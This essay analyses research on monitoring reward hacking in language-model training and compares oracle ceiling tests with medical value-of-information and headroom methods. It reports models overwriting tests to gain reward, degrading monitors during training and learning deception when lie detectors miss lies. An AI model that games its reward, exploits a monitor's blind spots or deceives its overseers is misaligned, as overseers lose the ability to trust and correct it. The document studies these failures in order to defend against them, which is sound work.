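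### The ceiling

The team trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, on 992 programming problems of medium or high difficulty. A correct solution earned 3 points, and properly formatted code earned another 0.5. The run_tests() loophole also let the model earn the 3 points by writing its own tests. The team counted an answer as a hack if it passed the model's own tests but failed the real ones.

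Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. In every run with the loophole open and no intervention, it began hacking within about 80 to 100 training steps. The finished models hacked in 79% of their answers on test problems. In another 14%, they overwrote the tests even though their solution was correct.

The team used each monitor in two ways, as a penalty and for screening. The penalty subtracted 3 points from every flagged answer. Screening dropped flagged answers from the training update, so the model learned nothing from them. The team ran each combination of monitor and method three times, with different random seeds.

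With ground-truth labels, penalties cut hacking to about 0% and screening cut it to 0.9%. The headroom was therefore about 79 points, almost the largest possible from that baseline. The models also solved more problems than models trained without the loophole, which surprised the team. One possible explanation is that models learn similar bad habits even without a loophole and the monitor discourages those too, but the team did not test this. Using loophole-free training as the ceiling for coding skill would have set the ceiling too low.

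The team concluded only that it is possible to remove hacking without harming what the model learns. The perfect monitor relied on correct tests, and a developer who had those tests and knew about the loophole could close it instead of using a monitor. Monitors would be most useful for hacks that no existing test catches, where nobody has the labels that produced the ceiling.

### Degraded oracles and real monitors

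The realistic monitors were a probe and a language-model judge, Claude Haiku 4.5. The table shows how much the models hacked after training with penalties.

| Monitor | Accuracy during training | Hacking after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 79% |
| Perfect oracle | 100% | about 0% |
| Degraded oracle | 90% | 15% on average |
| Degraded oracle | 70% | below 20% in every run |
| Probe | about 80% | 0% |
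| Language-model judge | about 50% | below 20% in every run |

The probe reduced hacking more than the oracle degraded to 90% accuracy, although it made about twice as many mistakes. It did not beat the perfect oracle, which reduced hacking to about zero. On this metric, the probe's capture fraction was about 1, against 0.81 for the 90% oracle. Each probe run generated about 51,000 answers, of which at most three were hacks.

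Screening worked less well with the realistic monitors. Hacking took hold in one of three runs with the probe and two of three with the judge. When a monitor screens out too many harmless answers, the few hacks it misses make up a larger share of the answers the model learns from.

Penalties also hurt coding performance, because a monitor that wrongly penalises good solutions discourages the model from writing them. Across all the monitored runs, monitor accuracy correlated with coding performance, at 0.75 for penalties and 0.83 for screening. At equal accuracy, screening left the models about 2 points better at coding than penalties did. Even when the judge kept hacking down, it preserved much less coding skill than the perfect oracle did.

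The team also tried inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction encouraging the model to exploit loopholes during training and removes it afterwards. It needs no monitor, but it gave only partial protection, and the results varied widely between runs.

### Why accuracy was a poor guide

A monitor's accuracy had no statistically significant relationship with hacking, partly because accuracy combines missed hacks and false alarms, which affect training differently.

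A hack that the monitor misses earns 3.5 points. One that it catches earns 0.5, because the penalty cancels the reward for passing the tests. If the monitor misses 10% of hacks, the average is

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

On a problem that the model cannot solve, an honest attempt earns at most 0.5, so hacking still earns more reward on average. This happened in the one run where hacking got past the 90% oracle. A penalty of 4 points would have reduced the average reward for a hack to −0.1, but it would also have penalized wrongly flagged answers more.

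More generally, let *t* be the share of hacks that the monitor catches, *f* the share of honest attempts that it wrongly flags and *q* the chance that an honest attempt solves the problem. With a penalty of 3 points, a hack earns 3.5 − 3*t* on average and an honest attempt earns 0.5 + 3*q* − 3*f*. Honest attempts therefore earn more when

*q* > 1 − (*t* − *f*)

For an oracle with randomly flipped labels and accuracy *a*, the right-hand side is 2(1 − *a*). An honest attempt therefore needs a success rate above 20% with a 90% accurate oracle, and above 60% with a 70% accurate one. The model solved about 20% of the training problems at the start, so the 90% oracle was borderline. Wong and colleagues estimate the success rate at about 35% by the time hacking usually breaks out. At that rate, an honest attempt earns about 1.25 points, compared with 0.8 for a hack.

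The condition depends on *t* − *f*, which can differ widely between two monitors with the same accuracy. The judge in the 2025 study was right only about half the time, but it caught 85% to 95% of hacks. If hacks were rare, it must have wrongly flagged about half of the honest answers, which makes *t* − *f* about 0.4, the same as for the 70% oracle. A coin flip is also right half the time, but its *t* − *f* is zero, so it gives no reason to prefer honest attempts. A probe that is 80% accurate can match a 90% oracle if nearly all its errors are false alarms.

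This calculation treats errors as random, but a real monitor's errors can follow patterns that help or harm. The team suggested that the probe might have been reacting to early signs of hacking, in which case some of its false alarms would have discouraged behaviour that leads to hacks. But a model can also learn to exploit a monitor's flaws, so that the monitor misses more hacks as training goes on. In the runs with realistic monitors where hacking took hold, the monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 points between the start and end of training, while in the others it changed little. The study had too few such runs to establish that exploitation caused the fall.

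### What three runs could not show

Most runs ended either with almost no hacking or with a rate of 40% to 60%, so an average over three runs can be misleading. The 90% oracle's average hacking rate of 15% came from one run with frequent hacking and two with little. If hacking had stayed rare in that one run too, the oracle and the probe would have looked about equally good.

Hacking broke out in one of the six runs across the two conditions. If the monitors were equally good, there would be a 50% chance that this run belonged to the oracle, so the comparison is very weak evidence that the probe was better. Nor does it show that the probe was reliable. Even if hacking broke out in 63% of runs with a given monitor, there would be a 5% chance of three clean runs in a row. Ten clean runs in a row would have the same 5% chance if hacking broke out in 26% of runs.

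The same caution applies to the ceiling. Screening with ground-truth labels kept hacking low in all three of the original runs, but when Wong and colleagues repeated it with ten seeds and longer training, hacking emerged in four runs. The labels were always correct, but an answer counted as a hack only if its solution was wrong, so screening left in correct answers that also overwrote the tests. Without a penalty, training did not teach the model to avoid overwriting the tests.

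If the true failure rate is 40%, three runs will all succeed 22% of the time, so the original result could have been luck. But the new runs also lasted 400 steps instead of 200, which gave hacking more time to emerge. Either way, perfect information about hacks did not guarantee a good result when the only response was to discard them.

### The 2026 results

Two conference papers in 2026 extended the work. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, presented at ICLR, adds a medical conversation task in which the model earns partial reward for flattering the patient. The best interventions performed about as well as training without a loophole and did not significantly increase hacking. The paper also lists imperfect monitors and variation between runs as obstacles.

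The paper by Wong and colleagues, presented at ICML, is a harder test of monitors and covers three tasks. Its standard probe for coding learned from examples of deception unrelated to programming. Before training began, this probe classified 76% of coding answers correctly, compared with 86% for the standard judge, a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters.

Neither monitor worked well as a source of penalties, and most runs still ended in hacking. Models trained with the judge were only slightly better at coding than before training, and models trained with the probe were slightly worse. The oracles degraded to 70% and 90% accuracy matched or outperformed both monitors on both hacking and coding. So an oracle that was wrong 30% of the time was at least as useful as a judge that had been wrong 14% of the time when tested in advance.

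This reverses the ranking from 2025, when the probe beat the 90% oracle. Chance may explain part of the change, but the probes also differed. The 2025 probe was trained on answers to the same kind of problem, written by models that had already learned to hack. Wong and colleagues trained a similar probe on answers from three runs that had ended in hacking. Hacking did not emerge when they repeated those three runs with the probe in place. The probe also suppressed hacking in seven runs with new seeds, although the model's activations changed in ways that made the probe less reliable.

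This kind of probe needs labelled examples of the hack it is meant to catch. A developer can collect them for a known loophole, but not for one that nobody has noticed. The 2025 probe's success is therefore better evidence that probes can stop known hacks than that they can find new ones.

The judges provide the clearest evidence that accuracy before training does not predict the result. GLM 5.1 is a more capable model than the Qwen judge, but their accuracy before training was almost the same, at 85% for GLM and 86% for Qwen. Models trained with GLM as the judge hacked less and solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for models trained with Qwen. GLM's accuracy fell less during training. Giving the judges time to reason before answering improved Qwen's results but worsened GLM's.

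Adding a second judge may not solve the problem. The Qwen judge's accuracy dropped by 43% in the first three runs with it. The accuracy of three other judges on the same answers dropped by 30% to 34%, even though the model had never trained against them. The judges seem to share weaknesses, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent monitors.

A low hacking rate can also hide damage to a monitor. In one run with a very sensitive probe, the model never started hacking. But when Wong and colleagues tested the probe on known hacks afterwards, it caught 48% of them, down from 89%. If the model had started hacking later, the probe would have missed about half of the hacks.

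### Penalties and problem difficulty

Wong and colleagues also varied how strongly the monitor affected training. They compared the average size of the penalties in the first 20 steps with the size of the other rewards. Runs with relatively larger penalties were less likely to end in hacking (correlation −0.65). Small or infrequent penalties did not stop hacking at all.

Large penalties created a different problem, since they can make avoiding the monitor more rewarding than solving the task. In the most extreme set-up, penalties rose with the monitor's score and could reach twice the reward for a correct solution. In 40% of those runs, the model stopped hacking the tests but ended up giving useless answers, a failure that a team measuring only hacking would have missed.

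Easier training problems reduced hacking even without a monitor. All ten unmonitored runs ended in hacking when the model could initially solve 20% of the problems, but only 60% of runs did when it could initially solve 49%. This fits the reward calculation above, in which a higher success rate makes honest attempts more attractive. Doubling the length of training on the easier problems made almost no difference, so they had not merely delayed hacking.

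The result also reduces the headroom for monitoring. If easier problems prevent hacking in 40% of runs, a perfect monitor can prevent it only in the remaining 60%. A ceiling measured only on hard problems would overstate how much monitoring can add once a developer has made the simpler change of using easier problems.

### Better-designed monitors

The team combined these lessons in two other tasks. In the medical task, the model could earn half the reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. In the second task, the model wrote short biographies, and the reward gave too much weight to the number of facts, which encouraged the model to invent them. The improved interventions flagged more answers and used easier training examples. The probe interventions also screened answers instead of penalising them, and the judge interventions used a more capable model.

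The ICML conference abstract reports that better design reduced hacking "across seeds from 70-100% to 0%" in these tasks. These percentages probably refer to the share of training runs in which hacking took hold, since the medical model agreed with some wrong diagnoses even before training. The abstract of a later version claims only a reduction to the level before training "in some interventions", and the discussion adds that no method fully removed hacking without affecting performance.

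The detailed results differ by task and monitor:

| Task and monitor | Change in hacking with the standard design | Change in hacking with the improved design |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, probe | No reduction | −22.4 points |
| Medical, judge | Some reduction | −23.2 points |
| Biographies, probe | No reduction | −9 points |
| Biographies, judge | No reduction | −86.2 points |

Both improved medical monitors reduced hacking to the level of a model trained without the loophole. The probe lowered performance by 1.2 points, and the judge caused no measurable loss. In the biography task, the judge eliminated hacking. If the judge's result is used as the ceiling, the improved probe's capture fraction was only about 0.10. The probe had caught 68% of hacks in its advance test but only about 30% of those that emerged during training.

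Even the judge's success with biographies depends on the metric. An answer counted as a hack if it was packed with facts and the person's Wikipedia article supported fewer than 20% of them. Training without a monitor produced biographies in which only 11% of the claims were supported, compared with 32% with the improved judge and 49% in training without the loophole. The judge therefore eliminated hacking as defined but recovered only about 55% of the lost factual accuracy.

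All these experiments used one small model that answered without writing out its reasoning first. The hacks were also known in advance, which made them easy to label. Wong and colleagues expect hacks in real deployments to be more varied and harder to describe, and larger models may behave in more sophisticated ways. The capture fractions could be quite different in those settings.

### How many lies a detector has to catch

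A separate experiment gives a rough idea of the detection rate a monitor might need. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied training in which a lie detector helps people rate a model's answers. They built a dataset of about 65,000 examples, each pairing a truthful answer with a deceptive one. The detector was a probe trained on 5% of the examples.

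The simulated raters preferred a lie to the truth unless the detector caught it. A truthful answer was worth 1 point, an undetected lie 2 and a detected lie −1. Cundy and Gleave used these values to generate the raters' choices and trained a model with 8 billion parameters on them.

If the detector missed lies at random and caught a share *t* of them, the average reward for a lie would be 2(1 − *t*) − *t*, or 2 − 3*t*. Telling the truth would then earn more reward on average if the detector caught more than a third of lies. In the experiment, the detector had to catch far more than a third to keep the model truthful. Under GRPO, in which the model learns from answers it generates itself, the share of deceptive answers rose sharply to over 85% once the detection rate fell below about 75%.

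The calculation is approximate because the model learned from a reward model trained on the raters' choices. But we would expect the gap between one-third and three-quarters if the model learned which kinds of lie the detector tended to miss. Random errors have no such pattern to learn, so an oracle degraded with random errors can make the required accuracy look much lower than it is.

The change was also abrupt. When the detector caught 95% of lies, 8% of the trained model's answers were deceptive, compared with 93% when it caught 57%. A detector with about half the ideal accuracy therefore provided much less than half the benefit. Cundy and Gleave recommend a detection rate above 90%.

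The required detection rate also depends on the training method. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on a fixed set of answers, so the model has less opportunity to learn which lies the detector misses. Deception stayed below 25% under DPO at realistic detection rates. GRPO could also produce honest models with a detector that caught only about 70% of lies, if training strongly penalised departures from the original model's behaviour. The same detector could therefore have a high or low capture fraction depending on how developers used it.

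These thresholds come from one dataset and from models already trained to be honest. Cundy and Gleave expect the same factors to matter elsewhere but the exact threshold to differ. Treating 90% as a safe level for reward-hacking monitors would be a mistake, especially since the Wong team found that a detection rate can fall a long way during training.

### What a funder could have inferred

A funder who had seen only the ground-truth runs from December 2025 would have had a good reason not to reject monitoring, because the headroom was 79 points. To get hacking below 10%, a real monitor would have needed a capture fraction of at least 0.87, but those runs didn't show whether one could reach it.

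The low hacking rate was also not very surprising. If a penalty reliably removes the reward for hacking, training no longer reinforces it, so most people would have expected a high ceiling whether or not real monitors were going to work. The low rate therefore probably had a likelihood ratio close to 1. It was more informative that the models still learned to code well, because penalties could have disrupted learning even when every label was correct.

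The degraded oracles and realistic monitors then gave the funder some evidence that imperfect labels could work. The main risk was then too much optimism. The probe had eliminated hacking in all three penalty runs, so the funder might have concluded that an 80% accurate monitor was good enough. Only the 2026 experiments showed that monitors with similar or higher accuracy could fail in most runs, and that advance tests could not identify which monitors would fail.

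The ceiling was still cheap to measure. The project's funding page on Manifund, *mitigating reward hacking through rl training interventions*, lists total computing costs of $7,909. At about $60 per run, three runs each with the perfect monitor, without a monitor and without the loophole would have cost roughly $540. Neel Nanda, who advised the project and declared a mild conflict of interest, supported funding it because he had not seen this kind of comparison done well before and considered the underlying problem central to alignment. Neither reason depended on any monitor succeeding. Another researcher commented on the page that the code gives reproducible results and speeds up new experiments.

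Testing real monitors took much more work. The study by Wong and colleagues involved 670 training runs, each taking about 8 to 12 hours on a high-end graphics processor, but covered only one small model.

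## What medical research funding shows about ceilings

Health economists have calculated ceilings on the value of medical research and new products since the 1990s, because public funders cannot pay for every promising trial and companies cannot develop every idea for a device. They have since checked how researchers interpreted those ceilings and, in one study, whether a ceiling predicted which devices a health service would adopt. Oracle tests in AI safety are too recent to check this way.

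*Value of Information Analysis for Research Decisions* (Fenwick, Steuten and colleagues, 2020) mentions pilot projects with research funders in the UK and the US but says that these methods have had limited uptake in real decisions. Most of the medical evidence therefore concerns what analysts calculated and recommended rather than what funders did.

### What perfect information is worth

Suppose a health service has to choose between a standard treatment and a new one. It calculates each treatment's net benefit by putting a monetary value on the health benefits and subtracting the costs. The new treatment has a 60% chance of being better by £500 per patient and a 40% chance of being worse by £500. On average it is better by £100, so without further research the service should choose it.

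If the service knew the truth, it would use the new treatment only if it was better. The average gain over the standard treatment would then be 0.6 × £500, or £300. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is £300 minus £100, or £200 per patient. Multiplying the 40% chance of a wrong choice by the £500 loss gives the same figure.

In the notation used earlier for decisions, *a* is the treatment chosen, *s* is the truth about the treatments and *u* is the net benefit:

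EVPI = E[ max*ₐ* *u*(*a*, *s*) ] − max*ₐ* E[*u*(*a*, *s*)]

EVPI is a form of headroom, because it compares the best decision made with the truth to the best decision made without it. No real study reveals the whole truth, so health economists also calculate the expected value of sample information (EVSI), which is the value of one particular study with a given design and size. If *x* stands for the study's results,

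EVSI = E[ max*ₐ* E[*u*(*a*, *s*) | *x*] ] − max*ₐ* E[*u*(*a*, *s*)]

A trial that identifies the better treatment 80% of the time would have an EVSI of £100 per patient in this example, half of the EVPI. That ratio is equivalent to a capture fraction. A trial that was right only 60% of the time would have an EVSI of zero, because even after an unfavourable result the two treatments would look equally good, and the service would lose nothing by ignoring the trial.

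To compare these values with the cost of research, analysts multiply them by the number of patients whose treatment the results could affect. They give later patients less weight, because a benefit now is worth more than the same benefit later. With 1,000 patients a year for ten years and a discount rate of 3.5%, the multiplier is about 8,600 and the population EVPI is about £1.72 million. The next table compares three invented trials that each cost less than this.

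| Trial | Chance of identifying the better treatment | EVSI | Cost | EVSI minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 70% | £0.43 million | £0.30 million | £0.13 million |
| Medium | 80% | £0.86 million | £0.60 million | £0.26 million |
| Large | 90% | £1.29 million | £1.40 million | −£0.11 million |

The large trial isn't worth its cost, even though it costs less than the EVPI. A £2 million trial could be ruled out without calculating EVSI, since even perfect information would be worth less than that. Under the standard rule in *Value of Information Analytical Methods* (Rothery, Strong and colleagues, 2020), a study must cost less than the population EVPI to be worthwhile, but costing less doesn't guarantee that it is.

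If a study informs only some of the uncertain facts, such as a drug's effect on survival, its value has a tighter ceiling. This ceiling, called the expected value of partial perfect information, is the value of knowing those facts exactly while the rest remain uncertain.

All these figures depend on the analyst's model of the decision. If the model in the example treated the new treatment's £500 advantage as certain, the EVPI would be zero, however doubtful the advantage really was. Rothery and colleagues therefore recommend giving every uncertain quantity a probability distribution. They also warn that analysts often ignore uncertainty about the model's structure, which amounts to assuming that the model is perfect. Leaving out uncertainty can make an EVPI too low, just as a flawed test can make an oracle ceiling too low.

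### Whether a low EVPI can rule out research

Eckermann, Karnon and Willan (2010), in *The value of value of information*, reject the standard rule for the general question of whether further research on a treatment could be worthwhile. They argue that an EVPI above some threshold is neither necessary nor sufficient for research to be worthwhile, because the cost of research ranges from very large to negligible.

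Suppose the population EVPI for a rare disease is £50,000. That rules out a £1 million trial, but a £5,000 analysis of existing patient records might still be worthwhile. A funder who closed the topic because of the £50,000 figure would miss the chance to fund that analysis.

The objection does not affect the rule for a particular study. If the study costs *c*, then

EVSI − *c* ≤ EVPI − *c*

so a study that costs more than the EVPI must have a negative net value. To rule out all research on the topic, the EVPI would have to be lower than the cost of every informative study. Since some studies cost almost nothing, it would have to be close to zero. Eckermann and colleagues are therefore right about the general question, and the standard rule is right once somebody has named a study and its price.

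Even with a fixed cost, the rule holds only if the study has no value beyond the decision in the model, an assumption that Rothery and colleagues make explicit. A trial that costs more than its EVPI could still be worthwhile if its results also helped doctors treat another disease.

Eckermann and colleagues recommend estimating the EVSI of each possible design, subtracting its expected cost and choosing the design with the largest difference, which in the table is the medium trial. Analysts should also subtract any harm to participants who receive the worse treatment during the study. This approach answers the funder's actual question but, unlike the EVPI, it requires analysts to predict how informative each study would be.

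### How researchers interpreted EVPI

Thorn, Coast and Andronis (2015), in *Interpretation of the Expected Value of Perfect Information and Research Recommendations*, examined what analysts concluded from the ceilings they calculated. They found 86 health care studies published from 1990 to 2010 that reported a population EVPI, and classified each study's recommendation about further research on a six-step scale from "beneficial" to "not beneficial".

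Sixty-six studies leaned towards more research, 13 leaned against it and seven made no recommendation. Only seven of the 86 calculated an EVSI, so at least 59 of the 66 that leaned towards more research lacked the figure needed to show that any particular piece of research was worth its cost. Few of the 86 mentioned the cost of research, and their estimates for a trial ranged from about £172,000 to £17.5 million.

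Thorn and colleagues point out that most of the positive recommendations also considered other factors and described benefits as possible, not definite, so it would be unfair to conclude that most of these analysts mistook a high ceiling for proof. Firm recommendations were rare. A statement that research "could be cost-effective" is consistent with a high EVPI, but a funder could not choose which projects to pay for from 66 such statements.

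Studies with a higher EVPI were more likely to recommend research. Those with an EVPI below about £250,000 did not typically recommend it, those between £250,000 and £2 million varied, and those above £2 million rarely advised against it. In a statistical model, each additional £1 million raised the odds of a positive recommendation by 56% (95% confidence interval 13% to 115%), and the probability of one reached 50% at an EVPI of about £1.48 million. Disease area, funder and country had no statistically significant effect.

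The £1.48 million figure describes how analysts behaved, and Thorn and colleagues warn against using it as a rule. At that value, the 95% interval for the probability of a positive recommendation was 0.29 to 0.70. The analysts may have had typical trial costs in mind, since those costs plausibly fall within the range where recommendations varied. But a threshold based on typical costs will be wrong for an unusually cheap or expensive study, as Eckermann and colleagues' objection implies.

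Two of the studies show why. In 2002, Forbes and colleagues assessed a drug for ovarian cancer, calculated an EVPI of £10.7 million and recommended further research. In 2009, Rogowski and colleagues assessed how long heart patients should take the drug clopidogrel and calculated an EVPI of £10.76 million, but did not recommend further research. Rogowski and colleagues expected a trial in that field to be very expensive, and the drug's patent was likely to expire during the trial. Rothery and colleagues list patent expiry among the changes that can limit how long research results remain useful. So both recommendations could have been correct even though the ceilings were nearly identical.

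The inputs to the ceiling also varied. Analysts assumed the treatments would stay relevant for between one and 30 years, and 38 of the 86 studies assumed ten. One study used far too large a patient population, which greatly inflated its EVPI. Thorn and colleagues kept studies with such flaws because they wanted to know how analysts responded to the values they calculated. The review did not check whether later research proved worthwhile, so it cannot show how often the analysts' recommendations were right.

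EVSI calculations are probably rare because they are difficult. Thorn and colleagues describe EVSI as conceptually and computationally complex, though Eckermann and colleagues argue that a standard approximation, the central limit theorem, makes it easy to estimate. *Rapid assessment of the need for evidence* (Glynn, Gc and Claxton, 2024) introduced an online tool that estimates the value of research from information already in a typical funding application. The tool focuses on uncertainty about the treatment's main clinical effect. A team used it in a successful application to the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Research for a study of shoulder pain, though this does not show that the calculation influenced the decision.

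### A ceiling on the price of a device

EVPI applies to a choice between treatments that people can already describe. A company with an idea for a new device faces a problem closer to an AI safety funder's, because its product does not exist yet. Cosh, Girling and colleagues (2007), in *Investing in new medical technologies*, propose a quick calculation for this case, which they call the headroom method. The company assumes the device will work as well as it plausibly could, then calculates the highest price a health service could justify paying. If the company has little or no chance of selling the device at or below that price, it should stop developing it.

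In this method, "headroom" is an amount of money. The calculation measures health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of life in full health. If a health service will pay up to £30,000 per QALY, then

maximum extra cost = £30,000 × maximum QALY gain

Cosh and colleagues applied this to laboratory-grown tissue for repairing the urethra. Surgeons increasingly used tissue from inside the patient's cheek, which worked but left a sore mouth. At best, engineered tissue could plausibly work as well without the soreness. Members of the public rated life with those side effects at 0.938, where 1 is full health, and clinicians estimated that they lasted 0.1 years. The maximum gain was therefore 0.1 × (1 − 0.938), or 0.0062 QALYs, and the ceiling was £186 per patient. Cosh and colleagues judged this unlikely to cover the cost of engineered tissue.

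The same calculation gave a very different result for an engineered bladder for cancer patients. Surgeons usually built a replacement from part of the bowel, and urologists rated life with one at 0.95. Over ten years, a perfect replacement would gain 0.5 QALYs, worth £15,000. Avoiding bowel surgery would save another £1,000, which brings the ceiling to £16,000. If the device cost £8,000 to make and 500 patients a year needed it, the company could earn up to £4 million a year above production costs.

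Cosh and colleagues call a favourable result a "necessary but not sufficient" basis for going ahead, and consider the method most useful for preventing bad investments. The ceiling also depends on the alternatives, so it can fall even when the treatment itself is no worse. An engineered bladder at first seemed to have a second large market among patients with an overactive bladder muscle, but few of them needed surgery, and botulinum toxin had recently proved effective for the severe cases, which removed most of the room for the engineered bladder.

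In *Headroom Approach to Device Development*, Girling, Lilford and colleagues (2015) write the ceiling as

*H* = savings in care costs + λ × QALYs gained

where λ is the most that the health service will pay for one QALY and the savings ignore the price of the device. One of their examples is a stapling device for haemorrhoid surgery, introduced in the UK in 1998. The calculation used only information available by 1995. It assumed that 90% of patients would spend two fewer days in hospital, at £300 a day, and that faster healing would add 0.009 QALYs. With λ at £20,000, the ceiling was £540 + £180 = £720. By 2007 the device sold for £420, and the body that advises the English health service on value for money had recommended it.

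### Why the assumptions have to be optimistic

A ceiling calculated from average expectations can stop a project that is worth continuing. Girling and colleagues imagine an implantable heart device that would cost £5,000 to make and add £3,000 to other care costs. Half of the experts expect it to add 0.5 QALYs, and the other half expect no benefit. At £30,000 per QALY, *H* is £12,000 if the optimists are right and −£3,000 if the pessimists are. The average is £4,500, which is less than the production cost, so anyone relying on it would abandon the device.

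However, the company can run a trial before it starts production. If the pessimists are right, it stops and loses only what it has spent on development. If the optimists are right, it can earn up to £7,000 per device. The expected value of continuing is therefore £3,500 per device, or £700,000 for first-year sales of 200. That could pay for the trial and the rest of development.

The trial's value depends on how the company describes its uncertainty. If it replaces the two camps with a bell-shaped range of opinion centred on 0.25 QALYs, a trial that removed all uncertainty about health benefits (perfect information) would be worth about £1,260 per device. A more realistic trial that halved the variance (sample information) would be worth about £830.

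*Headroom Analysis for Early Economic Evaluation* (2022), a systematic review, found 42 papers that applied the method. Only a third assumed that the product would be perfectly effective, and the rest used assumptions that the review classifies as realistic. A low result under realistic assumptions predicts how an ordinary version of the product would perform, so it cannot rule out a better one. Oracle tests have the same weakness if the oracle is a very good component rather than a perfect one.

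### A test on twenty devices

The most direct check of the method is a doctoral thesis, *The use of early economic evaluation to inform medical device decisions* (Chapman, 2013). *Early HTA to Inform Medical Device Development Decisions* (Chapman, Taylor and Girling, 2014) describes the design. The researchers took 20 devices and diagnostic tests from a UK database of emerging health technologies covering 2000 to 2009, calculated the headroom for each, and compared the method's predictions with whether the National Health Service (NHS) later took up the product.

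The method had a sensitivity of 92%, meaning that it had predicted success for 92% of the products that the NHS adopted. Its negative predictive value was 67%, meaning that two-thirds of the products it rejected did indeed fail to gain adoption. In a sample of 20, those percentages fit only a few possible counts. If the method gave a verdict on every product, the results must have been as follows:

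| Prediction | NHS adopted the product | NHS did not adopt it |
|---|---|---|
| Enough headroom | 11 or 12 | 6 or 5 |
| Too little headroom | 1 | 2 |

The method wrongly predicted success five or six times and wrongly predicted failure once. Between 65% and 71% of the products with enough headroom were adopted, compared with 60% to 65% of the whole sample, so passing the test was only weak evidence that a product would be adopted (a likelihood ratio of about 1.2 or 1.3). We would expect this if a high ceiling shows only that success is possible.

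The test provides much weaker evidence about low ceilings, because the method rejected only three products. One of the three succeeded, and with so few cases the 95% interval for the negative predictive value runs from about 9% to 99%. Low headroom could therefore be almost decisive or almost worthless as evidence.

Chapman attributes the results partly to the sample, which contained products already close to market. Developers had probably abandoned many of the weakest ideas before they reached the database. A test on early ideas would presumably include more products with little headroom, and the method might correctly reject more of them. Adoption is also an imperfect measure of success, since a health service can buy a product that loses money for its maker.

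Many of the errors seem to have come from circumstances that the calculation left out. Chapman found that the method generally indicated a product's prospects well when considered alongside the clinical and market context. In a separate case that Girling and colleagues mention, absorbable pins for correcting a big toe deformity had a large headroom. But similar pins for other conditions were already on sale at low prices, so no company could have charged anything near the ceiling. A headroom estimate can also be too low, because early calculations tend to count only a device's most obvious benefits.

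Chapman also interviewed 12 potential users of the method, who raised concerns about time, expertise and objectivity. Objectivity matters because the people best able to estimate a device's best plausible performance are often the people who want to build it. An inflated estimate would let the device pass, which may add to the false predictions of success.

### Where the comparison with AI safety breaks down

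In an oracle test, an AI team can often supply the true answers and measure the result, whereas a device company using the headroom method can only imagine a perfect device and ask experts what it would achieve. For example, the test of a perfect monitor against reward hacking used real training runs. Errors of expert judgement should therefore matter less for AI ceilings, and Chapman's results are a poor guide to how accurate those ceilings can be.

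Judging whether a ceiling is high enough to justify the cost is harder in AI safety than in medicine. Health economists have a price for a quality-adjusted life year (QALY), and epidemiologists can often estimate how many patients a treatment would help. In AI safety, there is no agreed price for reducing reward hacking by a percentage point, and nobody knows how many future systems will misbehave. A team may therefore know its headroom precisely but not know whether that headroom exceeds the minimum worthwhile effect.

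EVPI also assumes that better information cannot harm someone who uses it well. This holds for a drug trial, because learning the results doesn't change how the drug works. It can fail when the information is used for training, as with the model that learned more slowly from accurate rewards than from flawed ones.

Attitudes to risk may differ too. Rothery and colleagues present their formulas for a risk-neutral decision-maker, who cares only about the average result. That assumption suits a health service making many moderate-sized decisions better than a funder worried about a small chance of catastrophe. Such a funder might pay more for a monitor than the average harm it prevents would justify, so a ceiling that looks low on average might still be high enough to warrant funding.

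Finally, safety research may have uses that its ceiling leaves out. Genetic sequencing, which can test for more than 100 diseases at once, raises a similar problem in medicine. Girling and colleagues note that most of the resulting diagnoses have no specific treatment, but that families may still value a quicker answer or a warning about relatives at risk. They suggest asking what people would pay for the whole test instead of valuing each benefit separately. Similarly, the labelled examples from a failed monitoring project might help another team test a different monitor, but a ceiling based only on the first monitor would not include that benefit.

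## How to fund monitors and proxy methods after a ceiling test

A funder can use an oracle ceiling test to stop funding weak directions early, but the test alone cannot justify a large programme. If the ceiling is still low after the test has been checked, the funder should end support for the use the team tested. If the ceiling is high, the funder should fund another cheap test of whether a real method can come close to the oracle.

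### The decision procedure

Before anyone runs the oracle, the funder and the research team should write down what they are testing. For a monitor, that means naming the AI system, the kind of misbehaviour, the metric and what happens when the monitor flags something. They should also agree on the minimum worthwhile effect, because a team with a disappointing result has a reason to lower it afterwards.

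The next step depends on the confidence interval for the headroom:

- If the whole interval is below the minimum worthwhile effect, the team checks whether the test itself caused the low result, for instance through a narrow action set, a masking component or a reward that gave too little signal. If the ceiling stays low, funding for that use ends.
- If the interval includes the minimum worthwhile effect, the team adds runs until the result is clear or until more runs would cost as much as trying a real method.
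- If the whole interval is above the minimum worthwhile effect, the funder pays for a degraded oracle or a pilot, which is a short trial of a feasible method.

A decision to stop should come with a condition for retesting, because AI models change quickly. The best condition is a threshold for something that somebody already measures. In the earlier example of rare misbehaviour, the funder would retest once models misbehaved in more than 1.25% of tasks. A retest also makes sense if developers find a new way to respond to flags or replace the component that masked the improvement.

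The team may need new test problems for the retest. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) warns that researchers have to reselect benchmark tasks for each model, because the tasks get easier as models become more capable. On the old problems, a new model might show little headroom only because it rarely fails them.

After a high ceiling, the cheapest next test is often to rerun the experiment with random errors added to the oracle, since this reuses the same labels and code. If even small errors destroy the benefit, the funder can wait for better monitors. If the benefit survives, a pilot with a real monitor is still needed, because a model can learn to exploit a real monitor's errors but not random ones. The pilot should use the monitor exactly as the full programme would. The monitor's accuracy before training is a poor substitute for this pilot,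 as the experiments on reward hacking showed. The funder should pay for the full programme only if the pilot succeeds.

### A worked example

Suppose a funder is considering the invented direction from earlier, which has a 0.20 chance of success. The ceiling is high for 98% of directions that will succeed and 70% of those that will fail. In units of, say, $100,000, a full programme costs 10, a success is worth 60 and a ceiling test costs 0.5.

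A pilot costs 1. Whether their ceilings are high or low, 80% of the directions that will succeed pass it, and so do 20% of those that will fail. The table shows the expected value after costs of four strategies, for payoffs of 60 and 40.

| Strategy | Payoff 60 | Payoff 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Fund the programme at once | 2.00 | −2.00 |
| Run a ceiling test, and fund the programme if the ceiling is high | 3.70 | −0.22 |
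| Run a pilot, and fund the programme if it passes | 5.40 | 2.20 |
| Run a ceiling test, then a pilot if the ceiling is high, and fund the programme if the pilot passes | 5.46 | 2.33 |

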